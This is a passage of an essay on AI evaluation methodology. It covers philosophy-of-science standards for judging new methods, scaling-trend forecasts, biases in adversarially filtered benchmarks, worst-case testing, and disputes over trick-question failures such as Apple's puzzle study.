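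Lakatos wanted critics to be lenient with young programmes. As Sfetcu explains in *La tolérance méthodologique de Lakatos*, he set practically no deadline for the final verdict. He thought it could be rational to keep a theory through long periods without empirical success, and that scientists recognise an experiment as "crucial" only decades later. This describes the LSTM well. But a funder can't use a standard with no deadline to decide when to end a grant. In a later essay, Lakatos added that people may stay with a struggling programme as long as they don't deny its poor record.

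Larry Laudan drew the distinction more sharply in 1977, separating accepting a theory from pursuing it, or working on it. Scientists can accept the theory that has solved the most problems so far while pursuing a younger one that is improving faster. According to *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990), Laudan considered it rational to pursue a research tradition that is progressing faster than any of its rivals. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, warns that the phrase "theory choice" hides this difference. When two scientists seem to disagree about a theory, one may be judging whether to accept it and the other whether to pursue it.

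Von Eckardt criticises Laudan's rule, which has a problem when applied to AI. A method improves faster when more people work on it, so a neglected method will seem unpromising because it is neglected. Measuring progress per researcher or per unit of computing would be fairer, though it could still overrate a young method whose easiest improvements come first. *Rationally warranted promise* lists other criteria that philosophers have suggested, including how fertile an idea is and how coherent it might become, but these are harder to measure.

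Laudan's distinction suggests that evaluators may favour new approaches in what they fund and publish, but that nobody should favour them in what they claim. Suppose a new method scores 70 on a benchmark and an established one scores 74. A funder can pay for two more years of work on the new method without saying anything false. But a reviewer who adds five points for novelty and reports 75 tells users that the new method is better when it isn't. The inventors also can't tell from the reported score whether they are catching up.

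The rule is easy to follow in funding. If the extra money leads to real improvements, the score will rise as usual, and nobody needs to discount the higher score.

Publication is harder, because readers treat acceptance by a leading conference as an endorsement. "Generative Adversarial Nets" shows one way to limit this confusion, by stating explicitly that it does not claim better results. A protected venue could require every paper to report its unadjusted score beside that of a well-tuned baseline. It could also ask authors to name a result and a deadline, and count it against the approach if they miss them.

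The rule does not work when pursuing a method means relying on it. For example, a company may want to try a new technique for monitoring AI agents by using it in a released product. If the technique fails, users are harmed just as they would be if the company had accepted it because of a misleading score. The technique needs the same evidence as an established one before release, even if the company wants to encourage new ideas.

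### Comparing trends instead of single scores

Inventors of a new method often want to claim more than its current score, and may believe that it will overtake its rival as computing power grows. Testers can examine this claim without giving the new method a bonus by training both methods at several sizes and comparing how quickly they improve. Hooker similarly describes an algorithm's scalability as the gain in performance from additional resources.

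Suppose the loss of each method, where lower is better, depends on the computing used in training, C, as follows:

$$L_{\text{old}} = 2.0\,C^{-0.05}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = 2.6\,C^{-0.08}$$

The new method starts from a worse position but has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster. The two are equal when

$$C^{0.03} = \frac{2.6}{2.0} = 1.3, \qquad C = 1.3^{1/0.03} \approx 6{,}300$$

| Computing, C | Old method's loss | New method's loss |
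|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.589 | 1.799 |
| 1,000 | 1.416 | 1.496 |
| 10,000 | 1.262 | 1.244 |
| 100,000 | 1.125 | 1.035 |

In a benchmark run at C = 100, the new method would be 13% behind, and many researchers would drop it. At C = 100,000, it is 8% ahead. Both results are correct, so anyone who claims that one method is better has to state how much computing they assume.

But a team with a new idea can usually afford only the small runs. Suppose it tests both methods at 100 and 1,000 and extends the lines. If each of the four measured losses could be off by 1% in either direction, the predicted crossing could fall anywhere between about 2,100 and 380,000. A forecast at the upper end of that range would show the new method still behind at 100,000, where it is in fact comfortably ahead.

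The predicted crossing point also depends on the formula. The equations above let loss fall towards zero, but real loss probably levels off at some minimum, because no model can predict text perfectly. If that minimum were 1.0 for both methods, the curves could pass exactly through the same four measurements and cross at about 23,000 instead of 6,300. We can't tell from the small runs which formula is right.

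Real forecasts have the same problem. For example, later tests cast doubt on the prediction that the optimizer Muon would fall behind AdamW in larger models. Trends can also favour an established method because of its past tuning, as happened when researchers scaled Muon's settings by a rule suited to AdamW. A tester who knows how to scale only the older method will underestimate how much the new one improves with scale.

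More computing tends to improve performance, but Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that such trends usually hold only within closely related settings. A trend measured on one dataset with one kind of model may not continue on another dataset or with another kind of model.

A trend from small runs is therefore a better reason to pay for a larger run than to declare one method better. The larger run has to be big enough to show a clear difference. At C = 10,000, the two methods in the example differ by only 1.4%, which errors of 1% in each loss could hide. At C = 100,000, the 8% gap would be clear, but the run would cost ten times as much.

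## How adversarial tests are built and how they distort comparisons

Unlike most of the tests described so far, an adversarial test consists of items that its makers selected or wrote because some existing system gets them wrong. This makes the test hard, which is useful when leading models score near 100% on other tests. But the results depend on which system the items had to defeat, so two equally good models can receive very different scores.

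### Why researchers wanted harder items

One reason was that tests were becoming too easy for new models. When researchers released the language-understanding test GLUE in 2018, they thought the methods of the time could not solve it. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recount in *Dynabench* that within a year, leading models scored so high that the test could hardly separate them.

The other reason was that some high scores came from shortcuts. In a task called natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI is a large collection of such pairs. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to the language model BERT, on only the second sentences. It got 72.0% right, while guessing would get about a third. The crowd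 workers who wrote those sentences had evidently left clues in their wording, and a model that learns the clues can score well without comparing the sentences.

### Filtering out predictable items

AFLite is an algorithm for removing such items from an existing dataset. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a collection of commonsense puzzles, and Le Bras and colleagues later applied it to other language and image datasets. It works as follows:

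1. Train a reference model, such as RoBERTa, on a small part of the data, and discard that part.
2. Use the reference model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers.
3. Train a simple classifier on the lists for a random subset of items, and let it predict the answers to the others. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
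5. Remove a batch of the items with the highest scores, as long as the scores reach a set threshold.
6. Return to step 3, and stop when few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

Suppose the classifiers predict the answer to one item 50 times and are right 45 times. The item's score is 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.75 the algorithm may remove it. The assumption is that a crude classifier can succeed this often only by using a shortcut. Nobody has to know what the shortcut is, which is an advantage over removing known clues by hand.

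When Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite with RoBERTa to filter SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set explains little of the fall, since RoBERTa still reached 88.3% after training on a random sample of the same size. The accuracy of a version given only the second sentence of each pair fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter had removed many shortcuts, though not all. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. A classifier can predict an item because it contains a clue or because it really is easy. AFLite doesn't distinguish between the two, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove genuinely easy items.

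### Writing items until a model fails

People can also write new items against a model. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built a test called ANLI in this way:

1. A paid writer receives a short passage and a target answer, such as "contradicts".
2. The writer composes a sentence that should stand in that relation to the passage, and immediately sees how the model classifies it.
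3. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
4. When the model is wrong, two other people check the item. If they disagree, a third decides.
5. The researchers build a test set from the confirmed failures, train a stronger model on the other items, and begin a new round against it.

Adversarial NLI collected items in three rounds, the first against BERT and the next two against groups of RoBERTa models. In the first round, 18.3% of the items people wrote were confirmed model failures, and each confirmed failure took an average of 3.3 minutes to produce. In the second round, the confirmed failure rate fell to 8.1% and the average time rose to 5.9 minutes.

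Dynabench, a website from Facebook's AI laboratory, made this a continuing process for four tasks. Kiela and colleagues hoped that a test with new rounds would not lose its usefulness the way fixed tests do. The process also produced useful training data. After four rounds of writing and retraining, a model for detecting hate speech scored 94% on a separate diagnostic test, higher than the scores of the models originally evaluated on it.

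### Hard tests that screen their questions today

Many recent tests use language models to screen questions. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote questions and tried them on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed and went to human reviewers. The public test has 2,500 questions. The paper describes the models' low scores as "partially by design" and warns that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress.

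Other screens are milder. MMLU-Pro removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI systems that assist scientists, discards a multiple-choice question only if GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both get it right. *EuroExec* (2026), which concerns decisions by business executives, gave each question to two models from different companies and limited the share of the answer checklist they could satisfy to 60%. Some hard tests do not use models as a screen. For SWE-bench Verified, people checked whether each programming task was valid.

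### Two equally good models

Suppose models A and B each miss 200 of 1,000 questions, so both score 80%, and 100 of the questions they miss are the same. A tester who wants a harder test keeps only the 200 questions that A missed. A now scores 0%, while B scores 50% because it missed only 100 of them. If the tester had kept the questions that B missed instead, the scores would be reversed.

Write M_A and M_B for the sets of questions that each model misses. B's score on the filtered test is

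$$1 - \frac{|M_A \cap M_B|}{|M_A|}$$

The formula leaves out the questions that A answers correctly and B misses, because the filter has removed them. If B missed 400 of the original questions instead of 200, but still shared only 100 misses with A, it would still score 50% on the filtered test. B would then beat A on that test despite getting 60% of the original questions right to A's 80%.

Adding B to the screen restores the tie between A and B but does not make the test fair to other models. Suppose a third model, C, also misses 200 questions. Any two of the models share 100 misses, and all three share 50.

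| Questions kept | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Those A missed | 200 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Those A or B missed | 300 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Those both A and B missed | 100 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

C comes out ahead whenever A and B do the screening, because the tester has searched for their mistakes and not for C's.

A real language model would usually score a little above 0% on the questions it got wrong during screening, since it may answer differently the next time. This is the winner's curse in reverse, because the model's failures during screening were partly bad luck. In early 2025, o1 scored 8.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, which it had helped to screen. The newer o3-mini, which was not used for screening, scored 13.4% on the questions without images. Screening may explain some of that gap, but we can't tell how much from the two scores alone.

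ANLI is a clearer case. On MNLI, an ordinary inference test, RoBERTa scored 90.9% and BERT 86.3% after both had also trained on ANLI's first round. On the second round, which people wrote to defeat RoBERTa, BERT scored 32.6% and RoBERTa 19.3%. Guessing would have scored 33%, so BERT had not become the better model. RoBERTa scored below chance only because the test consisted of its mistakes.

### Eighteen models as filters

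Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took four datasets, two for language inference and two for commonsense questions, and filtered each one separately with 18 reference models. They tested all 18 models on every filtered version. They also changed AFLite so that its classifiers learned only from training data, which kept the test items from influencing the filter's training.

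Filtering with stronger reference models made the tests harder for almost all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest model. The commonsense tests also became harder, but most models still scored well above chance.

The ranking of the models changed with the reference model used to filter the questions, even when Phang and colleagues excluded results for models on questions they had themselves been used to filter. They suggest that filtering may make a test unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining questions may be so hard that the models are mostly guessing, which would make much of the ranking due to chance. With the strongest filters, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on the two inference datasets, so a few answers could move a model several places in the ranking.

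When a model was tested on examples filtered using that same model, it nearly always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and never rose. The few exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom. Chance does not explain this pattern.

The filters also tended to keep questions on which people disagree. Five crowd workers had labelled each inference item, and at least three had to agree for the item to enter the dataset. Agreement was consistently high on the items that AFLite removed in its first pass. It was lower on the items AFLite kept, and the stronger the reference model, the lower it was. When workers split three to two, a model that gives the minority answer loses a point even though two of the five people chose the same answer. Phang and colleagues could not determine whether such items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

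They also compared the models on ANLI and on a reading test that people had written against three models. They saw similar signs of a penalty, but the evidence is weaker because only two of their 18 models had served as opponents. The study also predates today's large chat models. The 18 models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most of them classified text rather than generating it.

### Wrong answers pass the screen

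Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong also raises the share of questions with a wrong official answer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong official answer, and a model correctly answers 90% of the other 980. The model misses 98 of those 980, and it is also marked wrong on all 20 faulty questions if it never gives the wrong official answer. The filter keeps 118 questions, of which 17% are faulty, up from 2%. If the model correctly answered 98% of the 980, about half of the kept questions would be faulty, so a better screening model requires more careful human checking.

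Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, they invited reports of errors, hired students to solve a sample of the questions, and used the results to correct the test.

Errors in hard tests can be common enough to change the conclusion about what models can do. Physicists re-graded six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) and found flaws in all six, including ambiguous questions and wrong reference solutions. In many cases, a model's correct solution had been marked wrong because the reference solution was wrong. Leading models did far better than their published scores indicated. The audit doesn't establish that screening caused the errors, but questions with such flaws would tend to survive a screen.

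### What a panel of models changes

Most current screens use several models, and later evidence suggests that this reduces the distortion. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, used stored results from many models to simulate screening panels of different sizes.

Suppose a tester screens questions with four models, including model A, and keeps only the questions that fewer than two of them solve. A's answer affects whether a question stays only when exactly one of the other three models solves it. If A fails, the question stays and counts against A. If A succeeds, the tester removes the question, and A loses the point it would have earned. Li proves that, if the tester scores the same answers used in the screen, a model's own answers there can therefore never raise its score compared with a screen in which an outside model takes its place.

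The penalty was smaller in a larger panel and also varied by benchmark. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, a model lost 4.07 percentage points in a panel of eight and 0.39 in a panel of 96. On MMLU questions, a model in a panel of eight lost 6.48 points. When Li scored the models on new answers to the same programming tasks, using a different prompt format, the penalty was about a third as large. Much of the loss is therefore specific to the answers used in screening, but some comes from lasting weaknesses of the model.

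Adversarial screening can also lower the scores of models from the same family as the screening models. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other models in that family scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models from outside it, than they did with a more varied panel. This matters for older tests such as Humanity's Last Exam because many of the newest models, though not used in its screening, are successors of models that were.

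Li also examined the MMLU questions that were kept in MMLU-Pro after screening by eight models, four of which belonged to the Llama 2 family. Among 75 systems, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order between the full set of questions and the kept ones, while random selections of the same size changed the order of at most about 39 pairs. Most of the 261 pairs involved systems that were close to guessing. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range expected from random selection.

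Li then added 79 systems built on the screening models. This produced 36 reversals too large to attribute to chance, and in every one the system that lost its lead was derived from Llama 2.

These results support Phang and colleagues' finding that the reference model is penalised, and extend it to that model's relatives. They also favour the more innocent explanation of unstable rankings, at least for panels, because most of the instability came from models that scored close to chance. However, Li drew the simulated panels at random, whereas benchmark makers choose theirs. The study also can't separate the effects of model screening from those of human review, because people reviewed the MMLU-Pro questions after the models had screened them.

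A test can favour the models used to select its questions if it keeps the questions they handle well. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept only harmful requests that at least two of five model families refused. Models from those five families might then appear safer than others. The paper checks for this by comparing them with three models from outside those families, and attributes the gap it finds to the strength of the Claude and GPT families, but it is hard to be sure with only three outside models.

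Screening also fails to remove shortcuts for good. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice questions that researchers filtered until Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20.4% of them correctly from the options alone. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, answered 51.5% correctly under the same conditions. The filtering had left in clues that Haiku could not use.

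### The dispute over adversarial collection

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agreed that the standard tests were broken but opposed adversarial collection as the general remedy. They wrote that finding items that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

Adversarial tests affect developers' incentives, because a model can top the leaderboard by making fewer mistakes than the reference model or just by making different ones. A developer could even avoid the reference model's training data so that the two models' errors overlap less. In the example of A and B, this would raise B's score without making B any better.

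Adversarial filtering also reduces a test's coverage. A reading test should include all the skills that reading requires, but a filter removes the items that the reference model handles well, and with them the skills it has already mastered. A new model that has lost one of those skills would not score lower for it.

Bowman and Dahl wanted researchers to repair ordinary tests directly, with more and better-designed items, more careful labels and separate measures of social bias. This is expensive. Raising accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors as raising it from 80% to 81%, but a tester needs about a hundred times as many items to detect it. They estimated that 500,000 items, each labelled by ten people, would cost more than $1 million even on optimistic assumptions.

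Kiela and colleagues accept several of these concerns. They recommend using several different kinds of model as opponents, combining adversarial items with natural ones, and testing new models on all earlier rounds as well as on good fixed tests. An ANLI item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for an SNLI item, but they argue that the extra cost could be a bargain if the test lasts longer. They concede that nobody can guarantee fairness to models that don't exist yet, but they think a varied group of good models will probably come close to revealing where the hard cases are.

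These measures help with some of the problems. Including natural items restores the skills that a filter removes. Combining rounds written against different models treats those models more equally. If half of a test consists of A's misses and half of B's, both score 25%. But C, which neither half was written against, would still score 50%, so it keeps its advantage. Li's results suggest that a large and varied panel makes this advantage small, which is a better defence than Kiela and colleagues had in 2021. That defence doesn't address the objection about coverage, and no panel can correct a wrong answer key.

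Bowman and Dahl still suggested using adversarial competitions occasionally, alongside frequent testing on an ordinary benchmark to guide improvement. In these competitions, people try to defeat each of several systems, and organisers compare how hard that was. This avoids the bias in the example, because people look for A's mistakes and B's mistakes separately.

### Typical performance and deliberate misuse

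Kiela and colleagues also defend adversarial collection on the ground that the average case is much less interesting than the worst case, which is what matters when people rely on a system in critical settings. Average-case and worst-case claims need different evidence. Let ℓ be 1 when system f fails on a request x and 0 when it succeeds:

$$\text{average case} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\ell(f(x))], \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_{x \in X}\, \ell(f(x))$$

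D is the mix of requests that ordinary users send, and X is the set of all possible requests. The average case is the share of requests from D on which the system fails. The worst case is 1 if the system fails on at least one request in X, and 0 otherwise.

To support a claim about typical performance, a tester needs a random sample of ordinary requests. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 ordinary requests would fail. Nobody has to search for failures, and a test made only of failures would be misleading, because Model A would score 0% on the requests it missed even though it answers 80% of its users' requests correctly.

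That sample provides little information about deliberate misuse, because someone who wants the system to fail doesn't choose requests at random. If one request in a million works, that person can search for it and then use it every time. They can also study the developer's finished defences before choosing what to try. A fixed list of requests, however difficult, can't adapt to the defences in this way, and a developer who has seen the list can train the system to handle it while leaving similar weaknesses in place.

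ANLI provides a harmless illustration. RoBERTa models scored 19.3% on the second round's test. After further training that included other items from the same round, they scored 44.3%, which looks like a large gain in robustness. The researchers then set writers to work against the improved models. On Wikipedia passages, the only kind used in the second round, 6.9% of the new items were confirmed failures, compared with 8.1% before. The models had become somewhat harder to defeat, but by far less than the score on the fixed test suggested. (Their score of 20.4% on the third round is no evidence either way, because that test contains only items the writers had used to defeat them.)

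Testing whether a system withstands misuse therefore requires opponents who can see how it responds and change their approach. If five specialists spend 40 hours without success, the tester has learned that five such people are unlikely to succeed in that time, but not that every harmful request would fail. Because the result depends on the opponents, the tester should also report their skill, time and access to the system. When comparing two systems, the tester should give each its own opponents with the same resources, for the same reason that two training methods need the same tuning budget.

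Kiela and colleagues' preference for the worst case is too general, because even in a critical setting nobody may be trying to cause a failure. A hospital that uses a system to sort its own letters mainly needs to know how often the system makes mistakes and how serious they are. A strange letter that would confuse the system matters less if no patient or doctor is likely to write it.

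## Trick questions and what a failure shows

A trick question is designed to expose one suspected weakness. Critics often present a failure on one as proof that a model cannot reason. In a famous case that Nguyen mentions, models that can solve research-level mathematics problems have also stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

That answer shows that the models can make mistakes with decimals, but it is hardly any evidence against the claim that they usually compare decimals correctly. If a model gets 2% of such questions wrong, someone who tries 50 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one failure to screenshot.

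Many people draw a stronger conclusion, which is that the model lacks the ability altogether. How well a failure supports this depends on how often a model that has the ability would fail anyway. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it, and a model without it would fail a certain question 95% of the time. If the wording is so confusing that a capable model would also fail 40% of the time, then after a failure the probability that the ability is missing is

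$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.40} \approx 0.70$$

If the tester improves the wording until a capable model would fail only 2% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.98. Asking ten more questions with the confusing wording would add much less evidence, because a capable model would probably fail many of them for the same reason.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), arguing that people and machines can respond differently because of limits that have little to do with their competence. For example, image classifiers sometimes give confident labels to patterns that look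 meaningless to people. But a classifier must assign a label from a fixed list, while a person can say that the picture shows nothing in particular. When experimenters gave people a choice of labels and asked which one the machine had assigned, people often identified it correctly. Firestone recommends giving people and machines the same limits where possible, and otherwise giving each a version of the task that suits them.

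A model can fail a question it has the ability to answer because the wording is ambiguous, the input format is unfamiliar, the answer length is limited, or instructions are missing. The answer key can also be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI announced an audit of 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software faults. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, and that some tests rejected working solutions. The share is probably lower in the benchmark as a whole, since OpenAI looked only at problems the model had failed.

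A model's defenders can misuse the distinction between competence and performance by blaming every failure on performance, which would make it impossible to show that a model lacks any ability. To avoid this, they should name the cause they suspect, remove it and see whether the failure disappears. The distinction also matters less to people who rely on the system. If a model keeps misreading charts in practice, its competence at reading them doesn't help a hospital.

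### Nested sentences

Andrew Lampinen ran a test of this kind in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022). In a sentence such as "The dogs that the boy near the trees feeds are hungry", the reader has to match "feeds" with "boy" and "are" with "dogs", despite the other nouns in between. Earlier research had concluded that language models handle such sentences less reliably than people do.

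The people in that research, however, had received instructions and a lot of training before the test, while the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some examples, with much less material than the human training, the models did better than the people had, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Lampinen also re-analysed the human results and found that people may at first have done no better than guessing on the hardest sentences.

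The original failure was real and gave users information about how models handled these sentences without a prompt, but it did not show that the models were unable to process them. Lampinen's result applies only to large models and does not establish that they process the sentences the same way people do.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published a paper on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested such models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

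- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping. With n of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
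- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The team chose puzzles partly because models may have seen the answers to popular mathematics tests. It tested o3-mini at two settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, and a smaller model derived from R1, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and the models could not use tools.

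On the easiest puzzles, ordinary versions of the Claude and DeepSeek models did as well as the reasoning versions or better, while using fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles. On larger ones, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero, with the drop beginning at seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain complexity.

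### Too many moves to write down?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blames the design of the experiment. One objection is that solutions for 13 or more disks exceed the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000. Lawsen acknowledges that this can't explain why models failed at eight disks, and suggests that they chose to stop early, citing someone else's replication in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

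In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks but defended the rest of the result, pointing out that the models made wrong moves long before the end. With eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves. This is a good answer, because shortening the output to save space would not by itself explain an illegal move.

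Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time and starting each new request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, the results were worse, and the copies often moved disks back and forth without making progress. The length of the answer was therefore not the main cause of the failures, at least for this model.

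A long solution also gives a model more chances to slip. If it makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of solving an n-disk puzzle without an error is p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1:

| Disks | Moves | Success with 1% error per move | Success with 0.1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
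| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that makes one mistake in every hundred moves would seem competent at five disks and hopeless at ten, even though its ability was the same. Asking for a few moves at a time would not help, because the total number of moves stays the same. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In that study, models had to write the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with randomly labelled disks, so a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a gradual build-up of small random errors.

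Shojaee and colleagues considered a related objection, that the random choice of words in a model's output causes the errors. When they removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1, it still collapsed, slightly sooner. But a model can make mistakes without randomness, so this does not rule out an accumulation of errors. A more serious problem for the simple calculation is that Claude got past move 100 with 10 disks but made its first error before move 50 with 12. Its error rate was evidently not constant and may rise with the number of disks.

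Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues replied that allowing programs would reveal nothing about reasoning, because solutions to these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data. Their doubt about what a correct program proves is fair. But they also found that giving models the solution method didn't help, which supports the same explanation as Lawsen's result. If the models already knew the method, their trouble was in applying it hundreds of times without error.

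Whether that counts as a failure to reason depends partly on the definition of reasoning. A comparison with people would make it easier to judge, but the Apple paper has none for these puzzles. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, which welcomed the paper, concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. It argues that machines should do better because people invented computers for this sort of tedious work, and a program could solve the puzzle in 1957. This is a reasonable complaint about reliability, but it doesn't support the conclusion that the models can't reason, since the same argument would imply that the people who fail can't reason either.

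### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's other main objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles in the original experiment were impossible. No sequence of crossings can get six or more pairs of actors and agents across in the three-person boat those puzzles used. The simulator counted every attempt at them as a failure, so a model that correctly said there was no solution would have scored zero.

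Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from the revised paper, explaining that six or more pairs need a larger boat, which changes the nature of the problem. They argued that their main finding still held because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Accumulated small errors do not convincingly explain failure on so short a puzzle. The researchers suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples.

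Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated this experiment too, using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs in a two-person boat, so not every reasoning model of the time failed at three pairs. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but often failed with five pairs and a three-person boat.

The success with 100 pairs also needs careful interpretation, because that puzzle requires much less planning than the five-pair one. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, so nobody is separated from their own agent. Repeating this moves all 100 pairs in 197 crossings. The model had to find this simple pattern and keep to it, and its accuracy in doing so is impressive.

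Lawsen found another mismatch in Blocks World, where the prompt asked for the shortest solution but the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest is much harder, and models may have spent effort on a requirement that did not affect the score.

### The puzzles in 2026

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles, including all of Apple's except Blocks World. The newer models often reached higher difficulty levels before failing. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable on River Crossing at levels where most of the others failed, and GPT-5 Pro went furthest on Checker Jumping. In Tower of Hanoi, however, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth level. No model was best on every puzzle, and all six failed at the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water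 with two jugs.

The study is weak evidence about why the models failed. The researchers counted an answer as a collapse if the model ran out of tokens, and they did not raise the limit for harder puzzles, so one of the objections to Apple's experiment applies here too. They also treat abrupt failure as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect a model that truly follows an algorithm to get worse gradually. But as the Tower of Hanoi calculation shows, a model with a small, constant error rate can also fail abruptly. Developers have released stronger models since, so the exact levels at which these six failed are a poor guide to the best models at the end of 2026.

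### Counting small kiwis

People also cite an earlier test by some of the same Apple researchers as proof that language models can't reason. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from the school mathematics test GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. A model that understood the original question should solve the others too. Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

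In a harder variant called GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such questions fell by up to 65%, and worked examples in the prompt generally did not restore it. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

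Other researchers found problems with the first part of the study. The ICLR blogpost *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that scores on sets of 100 questions vary by chance, even if a model's ability is constant. Llama 3 8B scored between about 69% and 81% on the 50 sets, which is within the normal margin of error for a model that gets 74% right.

The new numbers were also sometimes harder. One original question involved 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals from 100 to 500. The post estimates that the larger numbers in this template would make Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, 4.5 percentage points less likely to get all the sums right. Its overall drop was 5.9 points. The estimate comes from a single template, but it shows how arithmetic slips could look like a failure of reasoning.

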